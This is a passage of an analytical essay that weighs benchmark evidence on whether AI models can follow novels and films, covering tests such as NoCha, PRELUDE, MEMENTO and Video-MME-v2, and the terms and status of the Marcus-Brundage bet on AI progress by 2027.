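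The human score usually quoted for NoCha is 97.4 per cent. It comes from a check in which new readers of six of the books judged 152 claims and agreed with the original label on 148. This score is for single claims, whereas GPT-4o's 55.8 per cent is for pairs. GPT-4o judged 76.7 per cent of single claims correctly, so on that measure it trails people by about 21 points, not 42. If the 152 claims formed 76 complete pairs, the readers' four disagreements affected at most four pairs, so people would score about 95 per cent or more on the stricter pair measure, still well ahead of GPT-4o.

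GPT-4o judged 77.5 per cent of the true claims correctly and 75.9 per cent of the false ones. If its success on one claim were unrelated to its success on the other claim in the pair, it would have got both right 58.8 per cent of the time, slightly more than it did. The same calculation for Claude 3 Opus gives 53.2 per cent, compared with the 49.4 per cent it achieved. One would expect a human reader to get both right more often than this calculation predicts, because a reader who understood what happened would judge both claims correctly, while one who misunderstood it would get both wrong. GPT-4o seems instead to have given both claims the same verdict fairly often, perhaps because both sounded plausible.

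### Where the models went wrong

Karpinska and colleagues had readers classify 121 pairs by how much of the book a reader needs to judge them. The six closed models together got 59.8 per cent of pairs right when one or two sentences were enough, 47.6 per cent when the evidence was in one longer passage, and 41.6 per cent when it was spread over the book. Nearly half the pairs were of this last kind.

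Scores also varied by genre. The models scored 56.4 per cent on historical novels, 46.8 on contemporary ones and 38.8 on fantasy and other speculative fiction. A likely reason is that a model can use real-world knowledge to fill gaps in a historical novel, but has to get the rules of an invented world from the book. Length doesn't explain the pattern, because the historical novels were longer on average than the contemporary ones.

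Extra text can also make models perform worse. For four collections of short stories, the researchers gave each model either the whole collection or only the relevant story, with the same claims. Claude 3 Opus did as much as 44.5 points worse with the whole collection. Fiction.liveBench, a benchmark described by Epoch AI, tests this effect more systematically, with 36 questions about 30 stories, each provided in several lengths that keep the key details. If a model can answer a question from the short version but not from the full one, the question itself was not too hard for it.

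The models sometimes gave wrong reasons for correct answers. Three of the researchers checked the explanations for books they had read. Among explanations for correct verdicts, they found errors in 16.9 per cent of Claude 3 Opus's and 21.7 per cent of GPT-4o's. For a thriller by Laura McHugh, GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim about whom the heroine calls to dispose of a body, but supported its answer with an invented quotation in which a man puts his hands around her neck.

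The errors most relevant to Marcus's prediction involve things the author implies. In Benjamin Stevenson's *Everyone on This Train Is a Suspect*, a publisher, Wyatt, apologises to the narrator. The reader soon gathers that Wyatt thinks one of his authors, McTavish, has written the narrator a bad review. GPT-4o judged the claim about Wyatt's motive false, partly because the apology was vague and didn't mention the review. In a Nora Roberts novel, a ghost plays music to cheer up the heroine and tries to protect her from an evil spirit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not accept that the ghost was benevolent, because the text doesn't explicitly call her that.

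These are the inferences Marcus had in mind, and ordinary readers make them. The instructions may partly explain the errors, since they required the answer "false" if any part of a statement was false, and a model that applied this rule strictly might reject anything the novel only implies. But the instructions do not explain the invented quotation or the confusion over the chest.

NoCha scores then rose. In February 2025, Pham and colleagues reported that the best score so far was 67.4 per cent, achieved by OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, and called this far below human performance. OpenAI released that model in September 2024, so its score is weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026.

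Pham and colleagues also tried to teach the skill to small models. They trained these models on thousands of true and false claims that other models had written from chapter outlines of older novels. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved from 27.9 to 76 per cent on new claims of the same sort, but only from 16.5 to 32.2 per cent on NoCha. NoCha's human-written claims often depend on details that an outline leaves out. Scores on a test with questions written by a model may therefore greatly overstate how well models read novels.

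### Invented prequels

Yu and colleagues designed the PRELUDE benchmark to stay hard even for a model that knew the book. They had DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o invent backstories for 40 characters from 13 novels, and four people who knew the books well judged whether each backstory was consistent with the original. The benchmark has 795 items.

Some items are simple. In one, Eustace Scrubb of the Narnia books was born in London instead of Cambridge. Others take more thought. In one, Faria, the old prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, went to Goa as a Jesuit and became an expert on poisons by studying an Indian medical text. The annotators marked this as a contradiction because Faria never shows such knowledge in the story. By their count, 88 per cent of the items require evidence from more than one part of the book.

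Three other people, who also knew the books, judged 100 items and got 82 per cent right. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model, at 68.7 per cent, which is 13 points lower. The gap of more than 15 points that Yu and colleagues describe is in the F1 score, a measure that balances the two kinds of answer, on which people scored 81.7 and the best model 65.

The gap was much wider when an answer counted only if the reasoning behind it was also sound. People then scored 79 per cent. Among the models whose reasoning was checked, OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and reasons about what it finds, scored 51 per cent, and the others scored between 43 and 47. A model that guesses between two answers will often be right, so the reasoning scores are the better guide to understanding.

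PRELUDE is seriously flawed as a test of reading because no model received a whole book. The models worked from memory, from the web, or from 40 excerpts totaling about 20,000 tokens, while the books average 408,000. The people had read the books, in some cases many times. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better from memory than with the excerpts. PRELUDE therefore shows that knowing about a famous novel is not enough to answer this kind of question, but not how well a model could answer if it had the full text.

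This affects the conclusions Yu and colleagues draw about scale. They gave excerpts to Qwen models of various sizes and found that performance improved with size but began to level off above 32 billion parameters. Training on about 700 of their items did not help, which they see as a sign of intrinsic limits in how models reason over long texts. But neither a larger model nor more training can supply the missing 95 per cent of the book, so the experiment needs repeating with the whole text.

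Some of the labels are also debatable. Faria could have studied poisons without ever mentioning it. The annotators sometimes disagreed, for instance about whether a martial artist in a Chinese novel could plausibly be 120 years old. Questions that go beyond the literal text will always include some debatable cases, and a model should not lose marks for siding with a reasonable minority.

### Scores from 2026

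By 2026, models could take in much longer books. *SagaScale* (2026) tested 12 models on English novels that average over 250,000 tokens and Chinese novels that average over 320,000. Models wrote the questions using outside material that the tested models did not get. Most of the 12 did badly on such long texts, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. Giving a model the full text could work far better than giving it excerpts, which is another reason to distrust PRELUDE's scores as a measure of reading.

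The most recent scores come from *MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated two strong models of that year, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.5, on questions from four tests. One of the tests, NovelHopQA, has multi-hop questions, which require the model to connect several pieces of evidence. The answers are a few words or a short sentence, and another language model marks them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Searching" means that the model looked up passages instead of receiving the whole book.

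| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5, whole book | GLM-5.3, whole book | GLM-5.3, searching | Small trained model, searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteraryQA | 1,940 | 51.0 | 76.6 | 71.2 | 70.2 |
| NovelHopQA | 426 | 54.0 | 75.8 | 43.4 | 72.8 |
| NovelQA | 2,305 | 67.0 | 71.9 | 72.1 | 64.9 |
| SagaScale | 37 | 51.4 | 75.7 | 91.9 | 70.3 |
| All | 4,708 | 56.7 | 74.3 | 69.3 | 67.8 |

GLM-5.3 answered about three in four questions correctly when it had the whole book. That is far beyond anything GPT-3 could do, but most people wouldn't call it reliable. It is hard to say how far below human readers it is without giving people the same questions and marking them the same way, since people scored only 64.3 on NarrativeQA.

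GPT-5.5's scores are less precise, because Zhang and colleagues gave it at most 100 questions from each test. Its overall score of 56.7 is an average over that smaller sample, in which NovelQA, its best test, has less weight than in GLM-5.3's average. Weighting the four tests as for GLM-5.3 would raise the score to about 59. GPT-5.5 could also take in only 232,000 tokens, too few for the longest books. OpenAI has released stronger models since.

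Zhang and colleagues were mainly interested in the searching method. The model can search the book by meaning or by keyword and read the lines it chooses, but it has little working space, so it must write notes before the software clears away what it has read. In this setup, GPT-5.5 never wrote any notes, and its score fell to 13.1 per cent. A low score can reflect the software around a model as much as the model itself. GPT-5.5 was no worse at reading novels than before, so it would be a mistake to judge its ability from this score alone.

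The small model in the last column has 8 billion parameters. It scored 36.9 per cent before training and 67.8 per cent after Zhang and colleagues taught it to take useful notes. That is almost as high as the score that GLM-5.3, which is about 100 times larger, achieved by searching. The small model used an average of 23,000 tokens per question, and 70 per cent of the books are longer than 90,000 tokens, so it answered two thirds of the questions without reading most of the book. Most of these questions evidently test whether a model can find the right passages, which is a useful skill but not what Marcus meant by getting through an entire novel.

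It is also unclear how many of these books were new to the models. Zhang and colleagues think the models are unlikely to have memorised the more than 30 per cent of NovelQA's books that are not publicly released. That reasoning does not cover the other nearly 70 per cent, and Karpinska and colleagues believed that all of NovelQA's novels were available online. Asking the models the same questions without giving them the books would show how much of the 74 per cent comes from memory.

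### Motive, irony and theme

Nearly all these results come from questions about plot, specific details, and consistency, which testers prefer because the answers are easy to mark. *LongNovel* (2026), which tests models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, is similar, since its task is to detect false statements in summaries of novels. A question about why a character refuses a marriage proposal is harder to mark, because it may have several good answers and a bad answer may sound better than any of them.

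*KnowMe-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand a person, includes open questions, written by experts, about motives and about moments when somebody's behaviour is ironic or contradicts what they feel. GPT-4o marks the answers from 0 to 5. An answer gets full marks only if it captures the specific central metaphors in the expert's reference answer. This makes the marking more consistent, but a model that found a better reading than the expert's would lose marks.

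*The LALA Benchmark* (2026) has 236 questions written by seven linguists, two philosophers and two literary scholars, each with an ideal answer. A literary question might ask the model to recognise an allusion, or to explain how a change of voice affects the meaning of a passage. One linguistic question asks for an analysis of a sentence made up mostly of invented words, to make sure that no model has seen it before. Marcus's prediction was about subtle questions on whole novels. The questions in this benchmark are about sentences and passages, and most other tests with subtle questions don't use whole novels either. The tests that do use them mostly ask about facts.

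*Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025) partly avoids the marking problem. The model has to find evidence in a literary work for a scholar's claim about it. The claim is an interpretation, but it is fairly easy to check whether the model has found the right passage. Unfortunately, the works are out of copyright and mostly from the Western canon, so they are the books a model is most likely to know already.

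*From annotation to reasoning* (2026) argues for facing the difficulty directly, with questions such as "Why is this passage ironic?" It proposes developing the questions with literary scholars and collecting several human answers to each as examples of good answers, not a complete list. Markers would have to check an unexpected interpretation against the text before rejecting it. The paper also notes that a passage may support one reading until a later scene challenges it. Such passages would be ideal for tests on whole novels, because a model that found only the first passage would give a sensible answer that the rest of the book shows to be wrong.

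Current models can probably answer such questions much better than the 2024 NoCha examples suggest. But this is a guess based on their progress on other tasks, and the published scores on novels can't confirm it.

### A test that would settle the matter

The test should use unpublished novels. Publishers hold finished manuscripts for months before publication, and a tester could borrow 20 of them on condition that no AI company keeps the text. Readers and scholars would write roughly 15 questions per book about motive, irony and theme, and each question would have to depend on at least two parts of the story that are far apart. The tester would put the questions to a model that had only a plot summary and drop any that it answered well.

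The same questions would go to people who had just finished the book and still had it in front of them. Judges who had also read it would then mark all the answers without knowing which came from a model. The human score is needed because "reliably" is vague without a comparison. If people satisfied the judges on 80 per cent of 300 questions, an equally good model would usually score within six or seven percentage points of them. The margin would be somewhat wider in practice, since questions about the same book tend to be hard or easy together. The test could still distinguish a model that equals ordinary readers from one that is clearly worse.

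The novelist could reduce the influence of the judges' taste by writing two versions of the book that differ in one early scene. Suppose that in one version a daughter reads her father's letter before his funeral, and in the other she never finds it. The funeral chapter, in which she says nothing, is the same in both, but her silence means something different in each. A model that follows the story should explain her silence differently for each version, and the judges would only need to decide whether an explanation fits its version. As with NoCha's pairs, a model would not get credit for an answer that merely sounds plausible.

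None of this would be very expensive. The average NoCha novel has about 98,600 words and takes six or seven hours to read. Three readers for each of 20 novels would need about 400 hours, which would cost about $12,000 at the highest hourly rate that Karpinska and colleagues paid, not counting the time to write and mark the answers. They spent about $8,000 just on running the closed models.

If a model matched the readers on both versions of the stories, the part of Marcus's prediction about novels would be wrong about what AI systems can do, though he could still argue that the system was more than a bigger GPT-3. If it answered questions about the plot as well as the readers did but kept getting the characters' motives wrong, he would have much better evidence for his prediction than a list of silly mistakes.

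## Can models follow a film and know when to laugh?

The film half of Marcus's prediction is older than the GPT models. He first proposed the film task as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a judge in a typed conversation that it is human. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled about a third of its judges by posing as a sarcastic 13-year-old from Odessa. When Aaronson asked it how many legs a camel has, it answered "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" and changed the subject. On WKNO FM (2014), Marcus called the contest "kind of a gullibility test".

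### The comprehension challenge

Marcus proposed his alternative in *The New Yorker* that year and later quoted it in Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted a program that could "watch any arbitrary TV program or YouTube video and answer questions about its content". A machine can't pass this test with jokes and evasions. His two sample questions were why Russia invaded Crimea and why Walter White, the drug-dealing chemistry teacher in *Breaking Bad*, considered having his partner killed.

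A current chatbot could answer both questions without watching anything, because people have written so much about the invasion and the series. Marcus saw this problem at the time and, according to Vice's *Forget the Turing test we need a Turing championship*, his column suggested using films or books that nobody had yet summarised on the web. This supports Alexander's reading of the GPT-10 prediction.

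In *Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool*, Paritosh and Marcus (2016) objected that whoever writes a test decides, usually without explanation, which questions matter. So they designed a game for three strangers. The reader and the judge have seen the film, and the guesser has not. In each round the reader or the guesser asks a question about the film, both of them answer it, and the judge tries to tell which answer came from the reader. The questions and answers then go on a shared whiteboard, so the guesser gradually learns the story. The game ends when the judge can no longer tell the two apart. By then the whiteboard should hold about as much as somebody learns from watching the film. The questions from many games would make up the test.

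This method prevents a critic from choosing only questions that machines get wrong. It also discourages questions that people can answer without the film, because the reader earns no points for them. But a model that has read a film's reviews knows far more about it than a human guesser who hasn't seen it, so some questions that defeat the guesser would be easy for the model. The game also rewards trivia, because a question about the colour of a getaway car will expose a guesser just as well as one about why the driver betrayed his friends.

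Marcus returned to the challenge around the end of 2024 in an interview for Communications of the ACM (Leah Hoffmann, *Not on the Best Path*). He thought it was still beyond AI, saying that models might get it "sort of right some of the time", but much less reliably than the average person. His example was the line "I see dead people", from *The Sixth Sense*, whose ending makes the audience reinterpret nearly everything they have watched. Any recent model can describe that ending because its training data includes discussions of it. Marcus said he would be impressed when AI could follow such a twist in new films outside its training data.

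### How a model watches a film

A two-hour film at the usual 24 frames per second has 172,800 frames, too many for current models, so the software samples frames at regular intervals and converts each one into tokens. Sampling one frame per second leaves 7,200 frames, which take up 720,000 tokens at 100 tokens per frame, or 1.8 million at 250. A model with a limit of one million tokens could process the film at the lower level of detail but not the higher. Dialogue takes far fewer tokens, perhaps 15,000 for 10,000 spoken words. Testers therefore often give a model only a few hundred frames, or only the subtitles.

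Both shortcuts lose a lot. The average shot lasts 5.5 seconds in the amateur films studied in *Long Story Short* (Ghermi, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A two-hour film cut at that pace has about 1,300 shots, so 256 frames can show at most a fifth of them. Even sampling one frame per second can miss a wink. Subtitles preserve the words but usually not who is speaking, the tone of voice, or the look that shows a character is lying.

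Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, measured these losses by asking Google's Gemini 3 Flash the same multiple-choice questions about old films while varying what it received from each film. With no film, the model scored 26.6 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. It scored 39.3 per cent with 256 silent frames, 48.1 with a transcript of the dialogue, and 61.1 with the whole video and its sound.

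Written descriptions worked almost as well as the video. Gemini 3 Flash scored 58.9 per cent when it described the film in clips of about a minute, with sound, and answered from those descriptions. That is within the margin of error of the full-video result. Descriptions based on silent stills scored only 46 per cent. Letting the model search for relevant frames gave 28.8 per cent, barely better than guessing. A search that compares pictures cannot find a line of dialogue. Searching works much better with novels, where the text contains all the evidence.

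The benefit of extra frames is less clear. Bamman and colleagues found that going from 64 frames to 256 added at most 3.6 points for any model. But when Ghermi and colleagues gave GPT-5 the subtitles of short films plus a varying number of frames, its score rose from 39.6 per cent with one frame to 58.6 with 128. The spacing of the frames probably explains the difference. The short films average under 13 minutes, so 128 frames is one every six seconds, whereas 256 frames of a 90-minute film is one every 21 seconds. A two-hour film would need about 1,200 frames to match the short films' spacing.

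A model must also find the relevant moment among everything it receives. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?*, Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues (2025) marked the scene that settles each of about 100 pairs of claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 59.4 per cent of these pairs correctly when it had subtitles and frames from the whole film, and 74 per cent when all the frames came from the right scene. The gain must come partly from seeing more of the scene and partly from not having to look for it. Either way, the model could interpret many scenes that it failed to use when given the whole film.

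Showing a model fewer frames may also make its scores less trustworthy. *V2P-Bench* (2025), which tests models on questions about objects that people mark in the picture, found that shortcuts inflated models' scores, and more so with longer videos and fewer frames.

### What models remember about films

MovieQA, a 2016 set of questions about mainstream films, is a poor test of whether models can follow a film because the films are so well known. When Ghermi and colleagues gave language models the questions and the film's title but not the film, the best model answered 79.2 per cent correctly. GPT-4 succeeded mostly by recognising the film. It scored 71.3 per cent with the title, 53.9 per cent without it, and 31.4 per cent when the researchers also replaced the characters' names with neutral labels.

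They also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about the 50 most popular films of each year. Given only the titles, both models answered over 80 per cent of questions about films released before 2021, but far fewer about films released after their training data ended. The newer films on which they still did well were mostly based on famous novels or older films, such as *Dune: Part Two* and *Wicked*. A new release is therefore a safe test only if its story is also new.

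To get round the problem, Ghermi and colleagues built a test from 95 amateur short films on YouTube and Vimeo. They had people write 979 questions about setting, characters, story and theme. No model answered more than 24 per cent of the questions correctly from the title alone. The answers are a sentence long, and a small OpenAI model marks them by comparing them with a reference answer. When people and this model compared pairs of answers, they agreed 77 per cent of the time. Some marks must therefore be wrong, though this affects people's scores as well as models'.

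Doing well on the test requires following the whole story. A small model scored 22.3 per cent when it saw the films one shot at a time and 49.5 per cent when it saw them whole. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 59.3 per cent. People scored 91.7 per cent, though they took only about half of the test. The models' typical failures included not recognising a character in a later scene and not connecting events that were far apart.

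### Scores on full-length films

Zaranis and colleagues used 53 feature films averaging 88 minutes. They picked old films with few online reviews, hoping that models would not know them. Viewers wrote pairs of true and false claims about events they could remember without rewatching, and the pairs follow the same rule as in the NoCha test on novels. People who answered from memory after seeing the film got 84.1 per cent of the 868 pairs right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given frames and subtitles, got 63.8 per cent.

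The precaution about obscure films did not work very well. Given only the title and year, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 45.4 per cent, better than the 37.9 it got from watching silent frames. Oddly, it scored only 27.9 per cent with a Wikipedia synopsis, when guessing gives 25. It may have rejected any claim that the synopsis left out, true or false, which would score nothing under the pair rule. With subtitles alone it scored 58.9, so the pictures added only about five points, and they helped most with claims about emotions. The model did well on what the film shows or states outright and worse when it had to infer a character's intentions. Much the same weakness appeared in the tests on novels.

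Bamman and colleagues published the most relevant test in August 2026. It uses 61 sound films from 1963 or earlier, each among the 100 biggest earners of its year in the United States. Seven of the researchers watched the films and wrote the questions. Some questions are simple, such as which character smokes. Others are closer to what Marcus had in mind, such as why a murderer doesn't leave the scene right away, or whether the audience notices a doctor entering a room before the characters do.

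Since these films are famous, the researchers first gave all 779 questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with only each film's title and year. Each model got about 40 per cent right. The researchers then removed 151 questions so that the average fell to about 25 per cent, which is what guessing would give. This made the test fairer but also removed some of its subtler questions, particularly those about symbolism and how films portray social groups, because models are trained on criticism that discusses those topics.

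On the remaining 628 questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 61.1 per cent with the full video. The human score of 82 per cent comes from researchers who answered 133 questions about ten films. They had not written questions for those films and could go back to them as often as they liked. That sample seems to date from before the filter, so the two scores may cover slightly different kinds of question. Even these careful viewers disagreed with the official answer nearly a fifth of the time, partly because more than one option can be defensible, so a model would match people at about 82 per cent rather than 100.

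Gemini 3 Flash, the faster, cheaper version of Gemini 3, was the only model given the films with sound. The three stronger models took only the memory check. They would probably score higher with the film, but nobody has published those scores.

### Recent videos

*Video-MME*, a popular test from 2024, consists of multiple-choice questions about videos that average 17 minutes. Models improved so much on such tests that the same team made a harder one, *Video-MME-v2* (2026). It has 800 videos, most published in 2025 or later, with four linked questions about each.

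Some groups of four questions follow a chain of reasoning. If a character fakes his death, for example, the first question might ask what makes him look dead, the next which details don't fit, the third why he would stage it, and the last what really happened. Answers after the first mistake don't count. The other groups test one skill in several ways. Their score is the square of the share of correct answers, so three out of four earns 56 per cent. Both rules penalise lucky guesses. People scored 90.7, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.4 with sound and 38.2 without it.

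The gap shrinks from 41 points to 29 when each question is counted separately, with people getting 94.9 per cent right and Gemini 3 Pro 66.1. The writers also tried out their questions on models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and revised the ones that were too easy. That is a sensible way to make a hard test, but it exaggerates how far Gemini 3 Pro generally trails people, just as Marcus and Davis's choice of prompts did for GPT-3.

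The table brings the results together. The tests use different questions and marking rules, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Test | People | Best model, pictures and dialogue | Silent pictures | Dialogue only | Title only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur short films (Ghermi and colleagues) | 91.7 | 59.3 | 28.6 (GPT-5) | 37.7 (GPT-5) | 24.0 at most |
| Little-known old features (Zaranis and colleagues) | 84.1 | 63.8 | 37.9 | 58.9 | 45.4 |
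| Popular features up to 1963 (Bamman and colleagues) | 82.0 | 61.1 | 39.3 | 48.1 | 26.6 |
| Recent videos of about ten minutes (*Video-MME-v2*) | 90.7 | 49.4 | 38.2 | No figure | No figure |

In all four tests, the best model scores at least 20 points below people. The pictures clearly help, since the models do better with pictures and dialogue together than with either alone. But on the old features, most of their performance comes from the dialogue.

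### Knowing when to laugh

In 2022 Marcus wanted a model to identify when to laugh, but in the later interview he wanted it to explain why a line is funny. These are different abilities, since people often laugh at the right moment without being able to explain the joke, and a model may explain a joke well once somebody has pointed it out.

*SMILE* (2023) tests whether a model can explain why an audience laughed. The model receives a written version of a clip from a sitcom or a TED talk, including the words, a description of the picture, the speaker's facial movements and the pitch of the voice. A note marks where the audience laughed, and the model has to complete the sentence "The audience laughed because" in no more than 30 words. Because the note tells the model when the audience laughed, the task doesn't test Marcus's original question of when to laugh.

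*When to Laugh and How Hard?* (2022) uses the recorded laughter on a television comedy as the correct answer for when to laugh. A line counts as funny only if laughter follows it, and a longer laugh means a better joke. This supplies many examples without anyone having to label them. But recorded laughter partly reflects where the producers wanted a laugh, and feature films seldom have any. Many of the best jokes in films, especially ironic ones, make people smile rather than laugh aloud.

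Real audiences are harder to predict. *Timing In stand-up Comedy* (2026) tests a system that predicts whether a new laugh will begin within two seconds, using about 286,000 moments from 90 stand-up shows. Given one moment just before a laugh and another with no laugh coming, the best version rated the first as more likely to bring a laugh 64.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A version given only the timing of earlier laughs scored 64.3 per cent, so the comedian's words, voice and gestures added almost nothing. This is weak evidence about how well a large model could do if it understood the jokes, but it shows that a system can beat guessing without understanding them.

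These scores mean little unless we know how well people would do. Viewers find different things funny, and they laugh more in a full cinema than alone. A fair test would show the same film to two separate audiences and record when each one laughs. If each audience laughs 40 times and they share 28 of those laughs, a model that names 40 moments and matches 28 of the first audience's laughs has done as well as the second audience. If the audiences share only 15 laughs, the model needs to match only 15 to do as well. The tester should also count only moments when a good part of the room laughs, since someone will often laugh at a serious scene.

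### New feature films

Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind on newly released feature films, so the film half of Marcus's prediction is untested in the form he cared about most. The main obstacle is copyright. Bamman and colleagues explain that film companies often challenge even uses that should be legal, and that tests built on YouTube links lose material as videos disappear. Both Bamman's and Zaranis's teams therefore used old films they believed to be free of copyright. *Video-MME-v2* uses recent videos, but nearly all are under 20 minutes long.

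The results on old films suggest that the models tested so far would fall well short of an ordinary audience. Hollywood films of that period should be fairly easy to follow, because studios wanted clear stories about characters with definite goals, and tied up the loose ends. A recent film with an ambiguous ending would probably be harder. But the strongest models of 2026 have not been given these tests with the film itself as input, and a 20-point gap is small enough that a better model could close it. The film half of the prediction seems unmet for now, though this is less certain than the scores alone suggest.

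Studios already show unfinished films to test audiences, so a decisive trial would be fairly easy to arrange if a studio agreed. A tester could take ten films with original stories, excluding sequels and adaptations, a few weeks before release. The model would get each film in full, with sound and at least one frame per second, and the audience would answer the same questions after the screening. The tester could write the questions using Paritosh and Marcus's game, but with a model that has seen only the trailer and publicity as the guesser, to remove questions a model can answer without the film.

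For a film with a twist, the tester could stop the screening ten minutes before the end and ask both the audience and the model what is going on. Both would then watch the ending and say which earlier scenes now mean something different. Most of the audience should be wrong the first time and right the second, and so should a model that is following the story. The tester could detect a model that had read about the ending, because it would be right the first time.

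## Who decides whether a test has been passed?

Someone would still have to judge whether the model had done well enough, even if a studio lent its films and an audience answered the same questions. Marcus kept that role for the GPT-10 prediction but gave it up for a later bet with Miles Brundage, who expected rapid progress. Brundage had left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years, most recently as its senior adviser on readiness for AGI. On 30 December 2024, the two set out ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* and left the decision to a panel of judges whom both of them must accept.

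### The terms of the bet

Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Four are tasks one might expect an ordinary adult to manage: following a new film and knowing when to laugh, answering questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text, writing short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours. Two need an expert: writing a persuasive legal brief that cites only real cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description. The last four would be hard even for the most gifted people: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Four of the ten were already on Marcus's 2029 list. Marcus and Brundage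 left out that list's cooking task because they excluded robotics.

Only seven of the tasks don't mention a prize, so Brundage can't win unless AI manages at least one at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. He would lose even if a system equalled ordinary adults and competent professionals at everything on the list. Alexander complained about this in a comment preserved on the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Miles Brundage* page. He agreed with Tamay Besiroglu, among others, that Brundage had given Marcus terms that were too favorable. Alexander said Marcus talks in public as if AI were mostly hype, but the bet is about Nobel-level science. He didn't blame Marcus for taking the best terms on offer. Because of those terms, a win for Marcus in 2028 may be very weak evidence about whether models understand novels.

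The odds were good for Marcus too. If he loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Brundage needs at least a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even on average. If the ten tasks were independent and equally difficult for AI, it would need about an 89 per cent chance of completing each one. Marcus could sensibly have accepted even if he thought he would probably lose, and he and Brundage later added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. In January 2025 the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance. If they were right, Brundage's expected loss was about $16,000. Both men promised to donate their amounts whoever wins, so the bet decides who picks the charities.

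The judges may consult anyone, take months, and comment on how general the successful systems are. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but some tailoring to each task is acceptable. The judges must decide whether a task was technically feasible at modest cost, which Marcus and Brundage put at roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A task can therefore count even if no company has attempted it.

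That last rule protects Brundage from losing merely because nobody can make money from a task such as writing obituaries. It also requires the judges to rule on things that nobody has done. They could commission the tests themselves, but at the limit ten tasks would take $10 million and about two years of one person's work, and nobody will spend that to redirect $22,000 of donations. In practice, the judges will have to rely mostly on whatever AI companies and hobbyists happen to have tried.

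Marcus and Brundage also amended two tasks after the announcement. The biographies and obituaries must now match those in the *New York Times* for length and quality. This makes the task clearer but considerably harder. It was supposed to describe something ordinary adults can do, and few of them could do this. The proofs task changed after the mathematician Daniel Litt, who had doubts about it, discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had devised it. The system must now correctly convert all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The papers may rely only on results that are already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics, or that one can trace back to such libraries by reading a limited number of further pages. Marcus and Brundage said they would announce the limit later.

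### The ten tasks in late 2026

The most striking evidence is a report in Zvi's *AI #169*, a weekly summary of AI news from May 2026, that AI had completely rewritten Bun, a program for running JavaScript, in another programming language. The rewrite took nine days and came to more than a million lines, over a hundred times the length Marcus asked for. But the old version of Bun was an exact description of what the new one should do, whereas the bet requires the system to start from ordinary language or a conversation with a non-expert. A program of that size also almost certainly has bugs.

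Zvi called OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem the first truly impressive mathematical result by an AI. Paul Erdős's problem is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Zvi wrote in *AI #190* that OpenAI had released solutions to hundreds of other problems by October. It is unclear how the judges should treat these results, because there is no Nobel prize for mathematics and the bet requires discoveries that shift a paradigm, which usually means more than answering a question someone else posed.

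New proofs are also relevant to the proofs task, but that task requires a system to convert published proofs into a computer-checkable form. A system that finds its own proof can choose one that is easy to write in that form, whereas a system converting a published proof has to follow another mathematician's reasoning and fill in the steps that the author thought too obvious to mention. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) included many computer-checked proofs, but OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. If its model could reliably convert any proof, OpenAI would presumably have included a computer-checked proof for every result.

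Whether an AI has passed the video-game task can depend on the word "new", because the bet requires it to handle almost any *new* game. Planned Obsolescence reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after several months and about 112,000 steps, and that Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours. Both games are decades old, and there are guides to them all over the web. In *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out in 2026, AI agents using software tailored to the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels up.

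Lawyers have filed AI-written documents that cite non-existent cases. Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Experts Predict What Will Happen in 2026* reports that Stanford researchers built a benchmark from documented AI hallucinations (things a model has made up) and used it to track the spread of generative AI through four US state courts. These filings are poor evidence about the bet, because they show what busy lawyers do with an ordinary chatbot, whereas a system with a budget of $1 million could look up every citation.

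AI seems furthest from the two writing prizes. Zvi's October summary has a section on how model writing still needs work, and Planned Obsolescence calls AI agents' writing poor. In May, Zvi dismissed the Commonwealth prize in literature as "slop", meaning worthless AI-made material. If AI-written stories can get past a prize jury, the judges of the bet can't treat a prize as proof of quality and will have to read the books themselves.

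The table compares rough guesses at how a lenient judge and a strict one might rule on this evidence and on the tests of novels and films.

| Task | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| New film | No: models trail people by 20 points | No |
| New novel | Yes: most answers about plot are right | No: little evidence on motive, and too many errors |
| Biographies and obituaries | Yes: readable and mostly accurate | No: not at newspaper standard without invented facts |
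| New video game | Yes: finished two long games | No: old games, and weak results on a new one |
| Legal brief | Yes: a system can check its citations | No: nobody has shown that it never invents one |
| 10,000 lines of code | Yes: a million lines in nine days | No: not from a description, and not bug-free |
| Pulitzer-calibre books | No | No |
| Oscar-calibre screenplays | No | No |
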